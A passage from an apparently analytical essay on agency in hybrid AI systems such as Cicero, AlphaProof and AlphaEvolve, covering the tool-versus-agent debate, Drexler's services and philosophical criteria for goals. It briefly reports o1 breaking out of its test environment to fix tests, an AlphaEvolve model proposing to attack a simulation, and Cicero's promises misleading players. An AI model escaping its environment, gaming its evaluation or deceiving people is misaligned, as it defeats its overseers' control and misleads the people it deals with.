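AlphaProof's network and search also exchange little information. The search receives six tactics at a time and an estimate of the steps remaining. The network receives only the current proof state, so it has no information about what failed on other branches. It can pass on a general strategy, such as proof by induction, only by suggesting a tactic that begins one. But a tactic can introduce an intermediate claim or supply a whole piece of a proof, so the format can in principle express any proof that Lean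 would accept. The practical limit is whether the network suggests the right tactics.

AlphaEvolve's language models can edit only the part of a program that the user has marked, and the rest of the set-up can leave the program without information it needs. In the algebraic geometry experiments, the evolved function ranks singularities (points where a shape is not smooth) using only a fixed list of numbers describing each one. If two singularities have the same numbers, any function will give them the same rank, however good the language model is and however long the search runs. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* warns that the meaning of a result depends on this list, the test cases, the penalties in the score and the rule for stopping.

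A narrow connection between a hybrid's components therefore limits the system only if it leaves out something the objective depends on. Cicero's connection leaves out trust and explanation, which matter a great deal in Diplomacy, while AlphaProof's leaves out very little that a formal proof requires.

Some of the losses also happen before the parts are connected. Cicero's language model was trained first on general internet text and then on 12.9 million Diplomacy messages, and its designers added rules to block off-topic messages. AlphaGeometry's model was trained only on geometry, so it never had a language model's usual breadth.

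### Mixtures with some new abilities

The four systems look most like mixtures of their parents. Cicero chooses moves as its search parent does and influences people as its language parent does. AlphaProof searches and learns much as AlphaZero does, but it can write its own actions instead of choosing from a short list of legal moves. Most of AlphaEvolve's breadth comes from its language models, while the evaluation function and the evolutionary loop direct each run at a single score.

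Some of these hybrids can do things that neither parent could do alone. Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, can calculate whether England's support would be worth having and ask for the help its plan requires. AlphaZero cannot ask, and a model that only imitates Diplomacy players can ask but cannot do the calculation. AlphaGeometry2's engine and language models also solved problems together that neither solved alone.

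A new ability does not necessarily mean a higher level of agency. In the table, AlphaEvolve is the only hybrid that clearly exceeds both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on any scale. It does so on efficacy, because Google's engineers put its formula to use. Hybrids are more likely to gain something new in goal-directedness, which these scales don't measure separately. As in the lock machine example, a whole system can adapt to a new objective even if none of its parts does. AlphaEvolve comes close to this, because a new evaluation function changes which programs survive without changing any model's weights. But its language models also read the problem statement, so they may adapt too.

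### Tools, agents and services

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that it seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then reports the result to its user, along with the action's likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but he did not think it had a utility it sought to maximise.

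Suppose someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would show both plans to a person, who could reject the first, while an agent would carry out whichever scored higher. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* describes such a tool as a planning oracle. This description is useful because the tool still plans toward a goal and leaves only the execution to a person.

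In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools. He holds that every problem is ultimately a reinforcement-learning problem, so systems that act and learn for themselves will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that only calculate. Chan and colleagues give two economic reasons to expect more agentic systems. Such systems need less human labour, and they can find solutions that their designers would not have specified, such as a baffling move AlphaGo made in its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

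Approving an AI system's messages can take a lot of labour. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play, or one every 49 seconds. If a person had spent 30 seconds approving each message, the approvals would have taken 44 hours and delayed Cicero's messages during negotiation periods that lasted only five minutes.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because it is a tool to its user but acts more like an agent during a run. It returns a program, and people decide whether to use it, but to find that program it executes thousands of others and uses the results to choose what to try next. AlphaProof is similar, and most of its skill came from reinforcement learning. Both support Gwern's claim that systems improve by acting and getting feedback. But they got that feedback from computer code, without acting on the outside world, so a developer can get much of the benefit and still leave the final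 action to a person.

This works because Lean or an evaluation function can test each attempt safely, whereas Cicero cannot take back a message once it is sent. Gwern's argument is stronger for tasks like Cicero's, where a system can only learn what works by acting.

AlphaGeometry supports a different reply to Gwern, that a model trained only to predict can do most of the difficult work while a simple loop directs it. AlphaGeometry2 reached gold-medal standard without reinforcement learning.

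Developers may also be unable to keep a system as a tool, even if they want to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Chan and colleagues similarly warn of "emergent agency", which nobody deliberately builds but appears as a system's general abilities improve. Among the hybrids, the closest case is the AlphaEvolve run in which a language model proposed attacking the simulation of the three guards. AlphaProof had a great deal of reinforcement learning, but it could only write Lean tactics, so it had little opportunity to do anything comparable. In these systems, a general language model seems a more likely source of unplanned initiative than the search procedure.

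#### Could separate services do the same work?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that a highly capable AI would have to be a single agent pursuing its own goals. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each provide a particular service and together cover any task people want done. In an EA Global talk published under the same title (2018), he says agents are useful products of this technology but not central to it. The range of services would provide the generality that others expect from one agent.

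Google DeepMind divided the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems between AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof. Neither system needed a goal that lasted beyond the problem it received.

Later systems fit Drexler's account less well. In AlphaProof Nexus, AlphaProof still provides a limited service, but Gemini makes the overall plan and decides when to use it. A service with a narrow goal can therefore become part of an agent with a broader one. General models have also taken over some of the work of specialized systems, as Gemini Deep Think did at the 2025 Olympiad. Drexler's claim that limited tasks can add up to a wide range of useful work still seems right, but one general model may end up performing most of those tasks.

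### Can a system have goals that its parts lack?

A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan, remember and choose actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that such a system functions as though it had beliefs and desires, and makes plans based on them. Its goals are sentences that people can read. If a memory file contains "organise a party on Friday", the system returns to that goal every time it calls the model, and changes its plans if the venue closes. The language model alone would keep no lasting record of the party. In the published version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that their argument does not require these beliefs and desires to be real mental states, although they are sympathetic to the view that such states are real.

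None of the four hybrids is quite a language agent in this sense, because each has a separate procedure that rates moves, proofs or programs. Attributing beliefs and desires to them might still predict what they do, and for Cicero it often does. When England refuses a truce, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first, which an observer could foresee by assuming that it wants to win. Its promises are more likely to mislead the observer, because its planner does not value keeping them as most people would.

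A readable goal is also not always the one that guides the system. Software that stored the opposite of every task it received would have a perfectly readable memory but would pursue something its user had never asked for. The missing minus sign in an AlphaEvolve evaluation function is a realistic example, because that function, rather than the readable request for speed, determines which programs survive.

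Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, mention a stronger view, held by at least one of them, that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. If this is right, combining such a model with a search procedure gives an existing agent a new task and restricts what it can do, rather than creating an agent out of parts that were not agents. This would apply best to AlphaEvolve, which uses general-purpose Gemini models, and hardly at all to AlphaGeometry, whose small model learned only to predict geometry proofs.

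#### Agency from reinforcement learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. He compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce the correct outputs in its training data. Butlin says that both kinds of system meet a criterion for agency from the philosopher Fred Dretske, since both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But only reinforcement learning responds to an output's instrumental value, meaning its usefulness for achieving something else. Butlin concludes that, of the two, only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents.

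This criterion separates Cicero's planner, which relies on reinforcement learning, from its dialogue model, which relies on imitation. That division fits the evidence that Cicero pursues victory mainly through its planner.

AlphaProof is a harder case because its policy learned by imitation, but its own successes determined most of what it imitated. AlphaGeometry's model imitated proofs that did not come from its own attempts. By Butlin's criterion, AlphaGeometry contains no agent, even though the whole system keeps trying new points until it proves the theorem or runs out of rounds.

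For AlphaEvolve, the answer depends on what counts as learning. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* describes AlphaEvolve in reinforcement learning terms, with the program as the state, an edit as an action and the user's score as the reward. Programs that score well shape later prompts, so the system as a whole responds to the usefulness of its outputs. But no weights change during a run. If learning has to take place in a network, the only reinforcement learning that counts is whatever AlphaEvolve's language models had before the run.

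*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it took different actions, regardless of how it was trained. Cicero's planner clearly does this, because it estimates the results of moves it never makes. Cicero's value filter also predicts how players would respond to messages Cicero never sends. AlphaGeometry does something similar without any reinforcement learning, since its engine works out what would follow from points that do not appear in the final proof. Without the planner and filters, Cicero's dialogue model would meet neither this criterion nor Butlin's, unless imitating people had taught it to make such predictions internally.
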